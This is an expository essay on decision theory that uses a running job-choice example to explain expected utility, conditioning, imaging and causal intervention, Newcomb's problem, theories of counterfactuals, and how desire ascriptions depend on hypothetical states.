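# How agents represent and value states of the world that do not obtain

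## States, outcomes and the status quo

In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in choice, a hypothetical state is a way things might be that an agent represents in order to put a value on it. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which usually means an individual person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes. Anyone who plans represents hypothetical states all the time, and most of them never come about because taking one course means giving up the others. A stronger claim is that an agent could not value anything without them, because wanting something or rating it highly consists in comparing it with something else that could have been the case instead. Whether that is right depends partly on what the words mean, and "state", "world", "counterfactual" and "status quo" each have more than one established use.

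### Ann's choice

Ann can keep her job or accept an offer from a new firm. She thinks the firm is as likely to be thriving as not. Moving is worth 80 to her if the firm is thriving and 20 if it is not. Staying is worth 55 either way.

| | New firm thriving | New firm not thriving | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Move | 80 | 20 | 50 |

The rows are the acts available to Ann. The columns are states of the world, the conditions that matter to her choice but are outside her control. ("State" can also mean any way things might be, as it does in "hypothetical state".) Each cell under a state holds the value of an outcome, a way things may turn out that is specific enough for Ann to evaluate. Thoma writes in *Decision Theory* that this layout has been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the second edition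 (1972), Savage identifies an act with its whole row, as a function that attaches a consequence to each state, and sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state.

The numbers are utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and it need not track money or pleasure. Savage's examples of what a consequence may involve include health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so Ann's credence that the new firm is thriving is 0.5. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

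EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of credence(state) × utility(outcome of the act in that state)

The expected utility of moving is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so Ann stays. Thoma gives a similar example with the opposite result. A year living on a boat is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100. At even odds, the boat has an expected utility of 110, so the theory recommends it.

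To value moving at 50, Ann had to value two states, working at a thriving new firm and working at a struggling one. At most one of them could ever exist, and since she stays, neither will. Yet how she valued them determined her choice. If she had valued the thriving firm at 100 instead of 80, she would have valued moving at 60 and left.

The table depends on the assumption that Ann cannot influence which column's state obtains. If she is good enough at her work that joining the new firm would help it thrive, her credence that it thrives should depend on whether she joins. Theorists disagree about how she should then suppose that she joins.

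### How much an outcome has to include

"Works at a thriving new firm" is a thin description of a life. The philosopher James Joyce has a rule for when a description is too thin, which Thoma reports: if there is some circumstance whose presence would make the agent strictly prefer the outcome to the same outcome without it, the description has left something out. Ann presumably cares whether her new manager is bearable. So the rule splits the cell in two, then splits it again for the commute, and so on until each cell specifies everything Ann could care about. A complete specification of that kind is a world. (Savage used the word differently. His "world" is the object a person is concerned with, perhaps a dozen eggs, and his "state" is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant.)

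People don't make decisions at that level of detail. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand that a person survey every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now, because people cannot do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. They work with small worlds that ignore most distinctions, and he admitted that he had no general criterion for choosing them. Ann's 80 is therefore a single value for many different worlds in which the new firm thrives. According to Thoma, Joyce holds that this simplification is rational to the extent that Ann has good reason to think the full problem would give the same answer.

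The table can include more detail where it matters. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg ruins a six-egg omelet, the two states become four. Likewise, if Ann does not know whether she would fit in at the new firm, her table needs more columns. Further steps go into the rows. "Move, and ask for the old job back if it goes badly" is a separate act from "move", with its own outcomes, and its value might well exceed 55.

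Ann can also value things that are less specific than outcomes. A prospect is a proposition, something true or false, that an agent can value. Formally, it is the set of worlds in which the proposition is true. "Ann moves" is a prospect that covers both the good and the bad version of moving. Most philosophers take propositions to be the objects of preference, while economists commonly use bundles of goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Unlike cells in a table, prospects can overlap, which makes some ordinary statements of preference unclear. Preferring a dog to a cat may mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If the speaker already has a cat, it may mean preferring both animals to the cat alone. What the speaker already has helps determine which hypothetical states are being compared.

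### Why a score for the present is not enough

Suppose Ann scores her present job at 55 and has no score for anything else. She can't decide from this score whether to stay or leave, because a new job could be worth 90 or 5. She could adopt a rule such as "leave if the score falls below 50", but she would still have no way to choose where to go, and she would need some idea of what else is available to justify setting the threshold at 50 rather than 30.

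A utility of 55 also means very little by itself. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utilities with gambles. A worse outcome and a better one form the two ends of a scale. A third outcome's place on the scale is the chance of the better one at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and that third outcome. Ann's scale runs from 20 to 80, so 55 is 35/60, or 7/12, of the way up. This means she is indifferent between her present job and a move with a 7/12 chance, about 58%, of landing in a thriving firm. She stays because her credence that she would land in one is only 50%.

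The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. If we double every utility and add 10, staying is worth 120, the two outcomes of moving are worth 170 and 50, and moving averages 110. Staying is still the better option, and the break-even chance is still 7/12. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory concludes that an option has no absolute utility, at least without further assumptions. But this result is about measurement, and it leaves open whether Ann's contentment with her job is itself a comparison or something she has that a theorist then measures by comparing.

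In a case like this one, Ann needs more than a ranking of the three outcomes. *Values*, a page from a wiki on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they represent goals), describes an agent that can go left, which keeps the world as it is, or right, which leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. The agent can't tell which way to go just from knowing that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad. Similarly, Ann's ranking is the same whether the thriving firm is worth 80 or 100, but she stays in one case and moves in the other. To decide, she needs to know how much better or worse the alternatives are than her current state, although she is in neither of them.

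### Four things that get called counterfactual

The word "counterfactual" suggests something contrary to fact, and psychologists use it that way. The entry on counterfactual thinking in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Napoleon winning at Waterloo. Philosophers usually mean a sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", where A may turn out to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Jones shows exactly the symptoms he would have shown if he had taken arsenic. A doctor who points this out may be arguing that he did take it. Across these two usages, the word refers to at least four different things.

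One kind of state that does not obtain is an open option. While Ann is still deciding whether to move, she may yet do so, and her thought "if I moved, I would earn more" is counterfactual only in its grammar.

An agent can also represent a state that she believes does not and will not obtain, which is a counterfactual state in the strict sense. Once Ann has declined the offer for good, working at the new firm is such a state, as is working in the job she applied for last year and did not get. She may imagine working at the new firm the same way as before, but it can be an open option on Monday and a counterfactual state by Friday because her beliefs have changed. Such states play little role in Savage's theory. If Ann is certain that an event will not occur, the event is "null", and she is indifferent between any two acts given that event. She may still wish she had got last year's job, but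 the wish does not change her decision table.

Agents may also consider states they believe impossible. Ann cannot enjoy the outcome "works at a thriving new firm" in the state where the new firm is not thriving. Savage's theory still includes an act with that outcome in that state, because his acts cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives a similar example, an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. How far an agent can sensibly rank such acts is disputed. A state can also be logically impossible without the agent realising it. Savage's idealised person cannot be uncertain about the decimal expansion of π, because thinking hard enough would settle it, but real people can be uncertain about it and may seriously plan for a logically impossible state.

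In the remaining case, something that could have happened affects the value of what did happen. Suppose Ann moves and the new firm is struggling. She has the outcome she valued at 20, but she gave up a safe job she valued at 55 to get it, and she may mind that. Someone who landed in an identical job with no alternative would have no such regret. If Ann does mind, the job she gave up is no longer an option but is part of what is bad about the actual outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, start from dependencies of this sort between what occurs and what could have occurred, and hold that preferences based on them cause a whole class of problems for orthodox decision theory. The 20 in Ann's table would already have to include her regret, and it is not obvious that a theory which values each outcome separately should allow that.

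### Two meanings of the status quo

The 55 for staying measures Ann's future in her job, though it is easy to read it as measuring the job as it is today. She is choosing between futures, so she has to imagine staying just as she has to imagine the other options.

Suppose she hears that her present firm may close next year. So far her desk, her pay and the rest of her job are the same. Staying would be worth 10 to her if the firm closed, her credence in closure is one in four, and the news has no bearing on the new firm. Staying is now worth 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 10 = 43.75. Moving is still worth 50, so she should move. With these figures, moving is better whenever her credence in closure is above one in nine.

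"Status quo" can mean the present state or the future that follows if the agent does nothing. The rumour makes that future much worse but does not change the present. The future is what matters for Ann's decision, and the fuller definition includes it: the status quo is how things are and will go if the agent does not intervene. In the original version of her choice, her firm stays open, so the difference between the two meanings is not apparent. On the fuller definition, the status quo is partly hypothetical, like the other states. Ann has to represent it under uncertainty, and she can be wrong about it.

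Research on how people choose had the same ambiguity. Psychologists had found a bias toward the status quo, but had confounded it with a bias toward doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which things change unless somebody acts. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it led to change, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that resulted from action, whether or not the action had kept things as they were. At least part of the apparent attachment to the present state was therefore reluctance to act. Someone in Ann's position with that reluctance might do nothing while her firm closed, and lose the job she was trying to keep by staying.

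## How an agent constructs a hypothetical state

Ann valued moving at 50 by applying the same even odds to both rows of her table. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student goes wrong by treating an exam the same way. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has used one chance of passing for both options, although studying would raise it. To value studying, he needs his chance of passing on the supposition that he studies. To suppose a prospect is to treat it provisionally as true to work out what else would hold.

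The hypothetical state an agent constructs depends on which facts it keeps. *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz 2018) compares two ways of supposing that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*. Indicative supposition ("if he did not write it") keeps the fact that the play exists, so somebody else must have written it. Subjunctive supposition ("if he had not written it") removes Shakespeare's act of writing and the play with it, so nobody would have written it. Schwarz connects indicative supposition with testing hypotheses, and subjunctive supposition with planning, explanation and blame.

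A method of supposition turns an agent's credences over worlds into new credences on which a given prospect is certain, keeping some of what she believes and revising the rest. The value of an act is then the average utility of the worlds, weighted by the new credences. Three common methods are conditioning, imaging and intervention.

They can disagree about Ann. Suppose people like her mostly move when the new firm is thriving and mostly stay when it is not, although none of them influences how the firm does. Ann is undecided. She has the following credences in the four combinations, each of which represents many worlds.

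| World | Utility | Credence | After conditioning on moving | After imaging on moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, firm thriving | 80 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Moves, firm not thriving | 20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Stays, firm thriving | 55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays, firm not thriving | 55 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| **Value of moving** | | | **62** | **50** |

### Conditioning

Conditioning discards every world in which the supposed prospect A is false and scales up the others until they sum to 1:

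P(w given A) = P(w) / P(A) if A is true in w, and 0 otherwise

Ann's two moving worlds have credences of 0.35 and 0.15, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.3. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey based a theory of value on this operation. In his theory, the desirability of a prospect is its expected utility on the condition that it is true:

Des(A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w given A) × u(w)

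The desirability of moving is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, and the desirability of staying is 55. According to evidential decision theory, Ann should choose the most desirable act, so she should move.

The formula also covers prospects that are not acts. "The new firm is thriving" has a desirability of 72.5 for Ann, because if the firm is thriving, she has a 0.7 chance of being there and otherwise has her old job. "The new firm is not thriving" has a desirability of 44.5. These numbers measure how welcome each piece of news would be. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, treats a prospect as a region of logical space whose desirability is the weighted average of the desirability of its parts, and observes that even causal decision theorists tend to accept this. They object, however, to using desirability to choose acts. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished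 an act's value as news from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals, and argued that a rational agent chooses by efficacy.

Conditioning also fails for prospects that the agent is certain are false, because the formula then divides by zero. Once Ann has declined for good and her credence in moving is zero, she can no longer condition on moving, though she can still wonder how it would have gone. An agent that can prove it will not take some action has the same problem. Isaac Levi thought the problem arises earlier, while the agent is still deliberating, because she then has no credences at all about what she will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may legitimately have such credences, and that causal decision theory does not need them.

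### Imaging

Imaging was the philosopher David Lewis's alternative, in a paper of 1976. It keeps the credence of every world and moves it. If A is already true in a world, that world's credence stays where it is. Otherwise it goes to the nearest world in which A is true. A selection function determines the destination: it takes a prospect and a world and returns the world that would have obtained had the prospect been true. Writing f(A, w) for that world, the value of an act is:

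U(A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(f(A, w))

In the world where Ann stays and the firm is thriving, the firm would still have been thriving had she moved, because she has no influence on it. That world's probability of 0.15 is therefore added to the 0.35 already on "moves, firm thriving", for a total of 0.5. Likewise, the 0.35 on "stays, firm not thriving" is added to the 0.15 on "moves, firm not thriving". Moving is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, and Ann should stay.

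Lewis regarded both methods as minimal revisions, in different senses. Conditioning preserves the proportions among the worlds it doesn't rule out, so Ann's credences in the two moving worlds keep their ratio of seven to three. Imaging changes those proportions, but it never moves credence from a world to a dissimilar one. Imaging also works on Friday. If Ann's credence is then split evenly between the two staying worlds, imaging moves each half to the corresponding moving world, and she can conclude that moving would have been worth 50 in expectation.

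The results of imaging depend on what "nearest" means. If it meant a world where people behave as they usually do, the nearest world in which Ann moves might be one where the firm had been thriving all along, and imaging would reproduce the correlation it was supposed to ignore. Schwarz notes that the selection function has to be specified much more fully before the method yields predictions. When the supposed event happens at a particular time, the relevant worlds usually match the actual one until shortly before that time, diverge just enough to let the event happen, and then obey the actual laws. Joyce, who uses imaging in his version of causal decision theory, uses the agent's views about causal relations to guide where the credence goes. Ann therefore has to know already that the firm's fortunes are independent of her move, because she cannot learn this from imaging.

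### Intervention

Causal models make that knowledge explicit. In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. Suppose the firm's condition affects the impression that it makes on candidates, and a good impression gives Ann a hunch in favour of moving:

firm's condition → hunch → move

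The model breaks her credences into three factors:

P(firm, hunch, move) = P(firm) × P(hunch given firm) × P(move given hunch)

To intervene on "move" is to set it to a value and delete the rule that normally produces it. The arrow from hunch to move disappears, and with it the last factor:

P(firm, hunch given do(move)) = P(firm) × P(hunch given firm)

"Do(move)" means that the variable is set, not observed. The remaining formula leaves the odds on the firm even, so moving is worth 50. Arrows that leave the act stay in place. If Ann were so good at her work that joining would raise the firm's chance of thriving to 0.7, an arrow would run from her move to the firm's later condition, and moving would be worth 62 under intervention. Imaging would give the same value with a suitable selection function. The disagreement with conditioning concerns only correlations that do not come from the act's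 effects.

Ann needs more than one kind of supposition to fill in a single cell of her table. The encyclopedia reports Paul Weirich's argument about a bet that the capital of Missouri is Jefferson City. Someone considering the bet supposes indicatively that the capital is in fact St. Louis, and supposes subjunctively that he makes the bet, asking what would happen if he were to do so. Likewise, to value "moves, firm not thriving", Ann supposes that the firm is in fact struggling, not that her move would make it struggle, and asks how things would go if she were to move.

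### Ann's hunch

Ann's beliefs and utilities are the same under all three methods, but she should move according to conditioning and stay according to the two causal methods. In her case, an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. The encyclopedia treats this feature as essential to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for this dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

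Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is proportional to money. Under conditioning, taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under the causal methods, taking one box is worth p × $1 million, where p is the agent's credence that the million is there. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, because the contents no longer depend on the choice.

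People who take one box usually leave richer, and defenders of that choice consider this decisive. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone who found a million in the opaque box would have had another thousand by taking both. The same argument applies to Ann. People like her who move average 62, and those who stay average 55. The movers did better because they were more often facing a thriving firm, and moving would not put Ann in their position if her firm is struggling. The causal answer seems better supported as a guide to choosing an act, though an advocate of conditioning can still question whether the case is possible.

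The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own mind will never face this conflict. Suppose a thriving firm gives candidates a good hunch 75% of the time and a struggling firm does so 25% of the time. People like Ann move 90% of the time with a good hunch and 10% of the time without one. These figures produce exactly the credences in the table. Before Ann checks how she feels, her credence that she has a good hunch is 0.5. Conditioning on moving raises it to 0.9, because people with good hunches are much more likely to move. The extra 12 points come from this increase, since a good hunch is evidence that the firm is thriving.

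Now let her check. If she finds a good hunch, her credence that the firm is thriving becomes 0.75. Conditioning on moving as well adds nothing, because the hunch already contains all the evidence the move could supply:

P(thriving given hunch and move) = P(thriving given hunch)

If Ann finds that she has a good hunch about moving, then moving is worth 65 under both conditioning and intervention, and she should go. If she finds no such hunch, it is worth 35 under both, and she should stay. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it relies on a feeling the agent can detect by introspection. It also suggests that Ann shouldn't choose before checking for the hunch. If she moves only when she has a good hunch, she can expect 60, which is more than if she always stays.

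Lewis and John Pollock objected to this defence on the grounds that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose by them, and a theory of rational choice should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows which beliefs and desires she has may not know how they lead to her choice, so she can still learn something from the choice. Eells answered with a version in which deliberation unfolds over time. Howard Sobel argued that this version does not make the theories agree in every case, and that when evidential theory gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger, who has developed the reconciliation further, grants that the theories can disagree when a predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. For Ann, the defence works if she can detect her hunch and it is the only link between the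 firm and her choice. If a recruiter's confident manner sways her without her noticing, the gap between 62 and 50 returns.

### Whether one world would have obtained

Imaging needs a selection function, and so does a theory of what counterfactual sentences mean. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C is true in the selected A-world. Two conditions on the function are nearly indispensable. The first, called success, is that the supposed prospect holds in the selected world. Without it, Ann could suppose that she moves but evaluate a life in which she stays. The second, called centering, is that a supposition that is already true selects the actual world. If Ann has moved, then supposing that she moved selects the world she is in.

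Theorists often also require the ordering of worlds by closeness to be consistent. If Ann travels by train in the nearest world where she moves, that world must also be the nearest one where she moves by train.

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, sought a connection between the meaning of conditionals and conditional probability. Lewis's 1976 paper became famous for a result that seems to show that no conditional can have a probability that always equals the corresponding conditional probability. In a letter to Lewis in 1972, Stalnaker proposed using the two for different purposes. To evaluate an act, the agent should replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I did the act, the state would obtain":

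EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(if A, then S) × u(A and S)

Under this formula, taking both boxes is the better choice in Newcomb's problem, and the result for Ann is 50. However, the formula assumes that for each possible act there is a fact about which state would result.

Stalnaker's function always returns exactly one world, and C is either true or false in it. So for any A and C, either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Schwarz gives a standard objection to it. If he had tossed one of the coins in his pocket, it could have landed heads or tails. Since he tossed none of them, not even complete knowledge of the physical universe and its laws would tell us which it would have been.

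Lewis rejected the principle. On his analysis, "if A, then C" is true when some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Worlds where the coin lands heads and worlds where it lands tails are equally close, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

Ordinary judgement does not clearly favour Lewis. Most people would put the chance that the coin would have landed heads at about a half, but on his analysis they should put it at zero. Stalnaker defended his view by arguing that the choice of world can be indeterminate. Whichever world is chosen, one of the two conditionals is true, so "one or the other" is true even if neither is determinately true. But the ordinary judgement may not be about a conditional. Schwarz describes a theory from Lewis and Angelika Kratzer on which the "if" clause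 in "it is probable that if he had tossed it, it would have landed heads" only restricts the cases over which "probable" ranges.

The dispute affects what Ann should do. In a variant of the case, the new firm would assign her by lot to a team worth 80 or a team worth 20, and would hold the lottery only if she joined. On Lewis's analysis, neither "if I moved, I would get the good team" nor "if I moved, I would get the bad team" is true. If Ann is certain of that, both have probability zero, so Stalnaker's formula gives moving a value of zero, against 55 for staying. Subtracting 100 from every utility should make no difference, but it lowers staying to −45 and leaves moving at zero. The formula now recommends moving, because the two conditionals' probabilities do not sum to 1.

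Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proves that if the probability of "if A, then C" always matches the probability of C after some method of supposing A, the conditional is Stalnaker's. An agent who is certain which world is actual gives every conditional a probability of 0 or 1. Her credences after supposing A must then also be 0 or 1, so the supposition moves all her credence to a single world, as in Stalnaker's account. Ann must therefore either accept that a supposition selects a single world or separate what she expects on a supposition from her credence in the matching conditional sentence.

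Peter Gärdenfors's generalised imaging makes that separation. It spreads each world's credence over several worlds where A is true instead of moving all of it to one. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* uses a function of this kind, which takes an act and a world and returns a probability for each world that the act might bring about there. In the lottery case, half the credence in each world where the agent stays goes to the good team and half to the bad one, and moving is worth 50 again, so a planner can value an act without assuming conditional excluded middle.

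Lewis's own version of decision theory dispensed with conditionals. It divides the worlds by dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does:

EU(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(K and A)

In the original case, Ann has two relevant hypotheses, "the firm is thriving whatever I do" and "the firm is not thriving whatever I do", and her credence in each is 0.5. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) suggests that the competing causal theories have more in common than it first appears. Schwarz supports this by showing that the formula with dependency hypotheses can be rewritten as a form of generalised imaging. But Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, objects that Lewis's theory still revises beliefs by conditioning. In his view, like evidential theory, it treats the agent as someone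 who produces evidence, and only imaging captures the supposition that deliberation requires.

### Deriving closeness from preferences

Most of these theories take the agent's sense of what would happen as given and compute value from it. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) instead construct the selection function from the agent's preferences. They begin by objecting to Savage's treatment of acts as functions from states to outcomes. An agent presumably has no access to these functions and may not think in terms of those states and outcomes, but she does have descriptions of what she could do.

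An act in their framework is either do(φ), which makes the description φ true, or a conditional of the form "if ψ then one act, else another". They take the do notation from Pearl, whose operation sets variables to definite values, whereas φ may leave almost everything unspecified. For example, a policymaker might compare do(minimum wage = $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing because true already holds. Everyone agrees that the minimum wage will be $15 after the first act, but people may disagree about whether businesses would close or replace workers with machines.

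Suppose Ann's offer does not specify whether she would work at the office or at home. Given her present situation, she is indifferent between "move" and "move and work at the office", but she likes "move and work at home" less. Bjorndahl and Halpern infer that she takes "move" to mean moving and working at the office, so they count the office world as closer to her present one. In general, a complete description X is at least as close to the present situation as another, Y, if the agent is indifferent between making "X or Y" true and making X true. Comparing every pair produces an ordering, and the selection function picks the nearest description that fits the act.

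Their theorem assumes that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Cancellation.** Suppose the acts a₁ to aₙ, taken together, give the same collection of results in every state as the acts b₁ to bₙ. If each a is at least as good as the matching b, except perhaps for the last pair, then bₙ is at least as good as aₙ. (Transitivity of preference follows from this.)
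- **Centering.** Making something true when it is already true is exactly as good as doing nothing.
- **Specificity.** Given a complete description of the present situation, the agent treats a vague act as equivalent to one of its more precise versions.
- **Transitivity of closeness.** If X is at least as close as Y, and Y is at least as close as Z, then X is at least as close as Z.

An agent who satisfies these conditions acts as if she had credences, utilities and a selection function, used the function to make each vague act definite, and maximised expected utility.

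The specificity axiom assumes that an agent evaluates a vague possibility by selecting a single world, so she must be indifferent between that possibility and one specific version of it. In the lottery case, Ann values "join one team or the other" at 50, the good team at 80 and the bad team at 20. She violates the axiom because she isn't indifferent between the vague option and either team, yet she doesn't seem irrational. The theorem applies to agents who resolve vagueness by settling on one version. It would need a probabilistic selection function to cover agents who spread their credence over several.

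The theorem also determines less about the agent than its conclusion might suggest. The proof allows almost any assignment of credences to her possible starting situations, because adjusting the utilities can compensate for the difference. Where she values two versions of an act equally, her preferences do not reveal which one she expects, and the construction breaks the tie arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about theorems of this type in general, because a person confused about bets may choose as if his credence in heads were 60% when the evidence has led him to a credence of 40%.

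The selection function still explains some disagreements that credences and utilities cannot. Two agents with the same beliefs about the present and the same values may prefer different acts because they fill in a vague description differently. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the result to sequences of acts, which allows plans like Ann's "move, and ask for the old job back if it goes badly".

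Ann's indifference between "move" and "move and work at the office" is evidence that she expects to work at the office, but it doesn't settle whether closeness depends on preference in any deeper sense. The natural explanation is that her expectation produced the indifference.

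## Why wanting and valuing require hypothetical states

Ann's indifference between two descriptions of her move followed from her view of what would happen. A stronger claim is that she could have no preferences, wants or values without such views, because nobody can define these in terms of the actual world alone. The arguments for this claim start from deliberation, the definition of preference and the meaning of "want", and they don't all support the same conclusion. The philosopher Andrew Bacon defends the argument from deliberation and also reverses the usual order, deriving what would have happened from what would have been valuable.

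### Options that an agent rejects

Bacon argues that deliberation needs a value for options the agent goes on to reject. If Ann declined the offer for a reason, it was that moving seemed worse than staying, and moving can only be worse if it has a value. A theory that assigned a value only to the actual world, where she stays, would have no value for moving. An agent who could value only the option she was going to take would have to know her decision before she began deliberating.

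A rejected option can have both an expected value and an objective value. Moving had an expected value of 50, but its objective value was 80 if the firm was really thriving and 20 if not. Ann doesn't know which, but the difference between expected and objective value explains how she could choose well and still be unlucky. If the firm was thriving, staying was the better choice on her evidence but left her 25 worse off than moving would have. Her life in her old job could be exactly the same whether or not the firm was thriving.

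Ann can't avoid hypothetical states by looking only at actual ones. She could value moving to a new firm by the average result of the many people who have done so, but she would have to suppose that she would do as well as they did, which was the mistake in the case with the hunch.

The argument applies only to agents that deliberate, and some agents act without a model of what their actions lead to. It also doesn't cover all of Ann's attitudes. Deliberation requires assigning a value to the alternatives, but liking something may not, since Ann may like her job without having any other job in mind.

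### Preference as a hypothetical choice

Savage's definition of preference might seem to cover more cases, because it applies whether or not the agent is deliberating. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, quotes it from the first edition of Savage's book: "loosely speaking", a person prefers one act to another if he would choose it if he had to decide between the two and no other act were available.

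Savage had to use the choices Ann would make, because the choices she actually makes provide far too little information about how much she values things. Her actual choice shows only whether she prefers staying or moving, and she would have made the same choice if moving had been worth 10 to her instead of 50. Placing 55 on her scale depends on her response to a gamble that nobody will ever offer her.

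Elliott calls the view that preferences largely or wholly determine what an agent's credences are "preference functionalism". Its supporters usually understand preferences as dispositions to choose, or as closely linked to such dispositions. He adds that the view need not be behaviourist, since credences could be real mental states that we identify by the preferences they typically produce.

On Savage's definition, preference depends on more than what actually happens, because it depends on what an agent would choose if someone made it choose. Only the theorist has to represent that hypothetical choice. A vase is fragile because it would break if it fell, even though the vase represents nothing. Similarly, a simple creature could have preferences in Savage's sense without imagining anything.

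Another reason to doubt the definition is that being forced to choose can change what a person prefers. If the new firm demanded an answer by noon, Ann might be annoyed enough to stay where she is, even though she had been leaning towards going. Asking people hypothetical questions does not reliably avoid this problem, because their answers differ systematically from their actual choices, even though the two usually correlate well.

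Indifference causes a subtler problem. Suppose Ann is indifferent between two desks at the new firm and would pick one arbitrarily. On Lewis's analysis of conditionals, "she would pick the left desk" and "she would pick the right desk" may both be false, in which case she correctly counts as preferring neither. On Stalnaker's analysis, one of them is true, even if it is indeterminate which, so by Savage's definition she prefers one desk to the other. A follower of Stalnaker could say that she prefers the left desk only if she would still pick it when a small bonus was added to the right one. Either way, the definition of preference depends on a theory of conditionals.

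Savage's definition also covers only acts. As Elliott explains, agents in Savage's system rank objects of choice, not arbitrary propositions. But people want many things they can't choose, like good weather or a promotion.

### The conditional inside a want

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker proposed that "wanting something is preferring it to certain relevant alternatives". The relevant alternatives are the possibilities the agent believes will come about if he doesn't get what he wants. In 1992, the linguist Irene Heim developed this into an account of what sentences about wanting mean, on which each contains a hidden conditional. "John wants you to leave" means that John thinks he will be in a more desirable world if you leave than if you don't.

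Von Fintel (2018), in *On the monotonicity of desire ascriptions*, compares Heim's rule with one he had proposed in 1999. Both use the agent's belief set, the set of worlds compatible with everything she believes. Writing Bel for that set and f for the selection function, simplified versions of the two rules are:

- **Von Fintel's rule.** S wants p if p is true in all the best worlds in Bel.
- **Heim's rule.** S wants p if, for every world w in Bel, f(Bel and p, w) is better than f(Bel and not-p, w). That is, the nearest world in Bel where p is true is always better than the nearest world in Bel where it is false.

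Before Ann decides, her belief set contains four kinds of world, because she may move or stay and the firm may be thriving or struggling. The best worlds are those where she moves and the firm is thriving, so by von Fintel's rule she wants to move. By Heim's rule, she wants to move only if she does better by moving in both conditions of the firm. She does worse by moving if the firm is struggling, so she doesn't want to move. She doesn't want to stay either, because she does worse by staying if the firm is thriving.

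Von Fintel objects to Heim's rule, remarking that it is "hard to have desires in Heim's world". In a case like the one he uses, a diner wants fish and would otherwise have a green salad, which is sure to be acceptable. She believes the fish may come undercooked. Since undercooked fish is worse than an acceptable salad, Heim's rule implies that she doesn't want fish.

His own rule has the opposite fault, since it considers only the best case. Blumberg's *On Preferring* adapts an example about insurance. Sue has a house worth $1 million and thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of burning down. Insurance costs $100, and without it she would lose $1,000 on average. The best worlds are those where she buys no insurance and has no fire, but like most people, she would rather be insured.

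Averages would solve both problems. Van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, considers a rule based on Jeffrey's desirability that an agent wants A if A is more desirable than the tautology, which is true in every world. The tautology's desirability is the average over everything the agent thinks may happen, including A. If the agent thinks A and not-A are both possible, this average lies between their desirabilities, so the rule gives the same result as comparing them directly.

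If Ann gives each of the four combinations a credence of one quarter, the tautology has a desirability of 52.5, and the rules give different results:

| Rule | Ann wants to move | Ann wants to stay |
|---|---|---|
| All the best worlds | Yes | No |
| Every matched pair of worlds | No | No |
| More desirable than the tautology | No (50) | Yes (55) |

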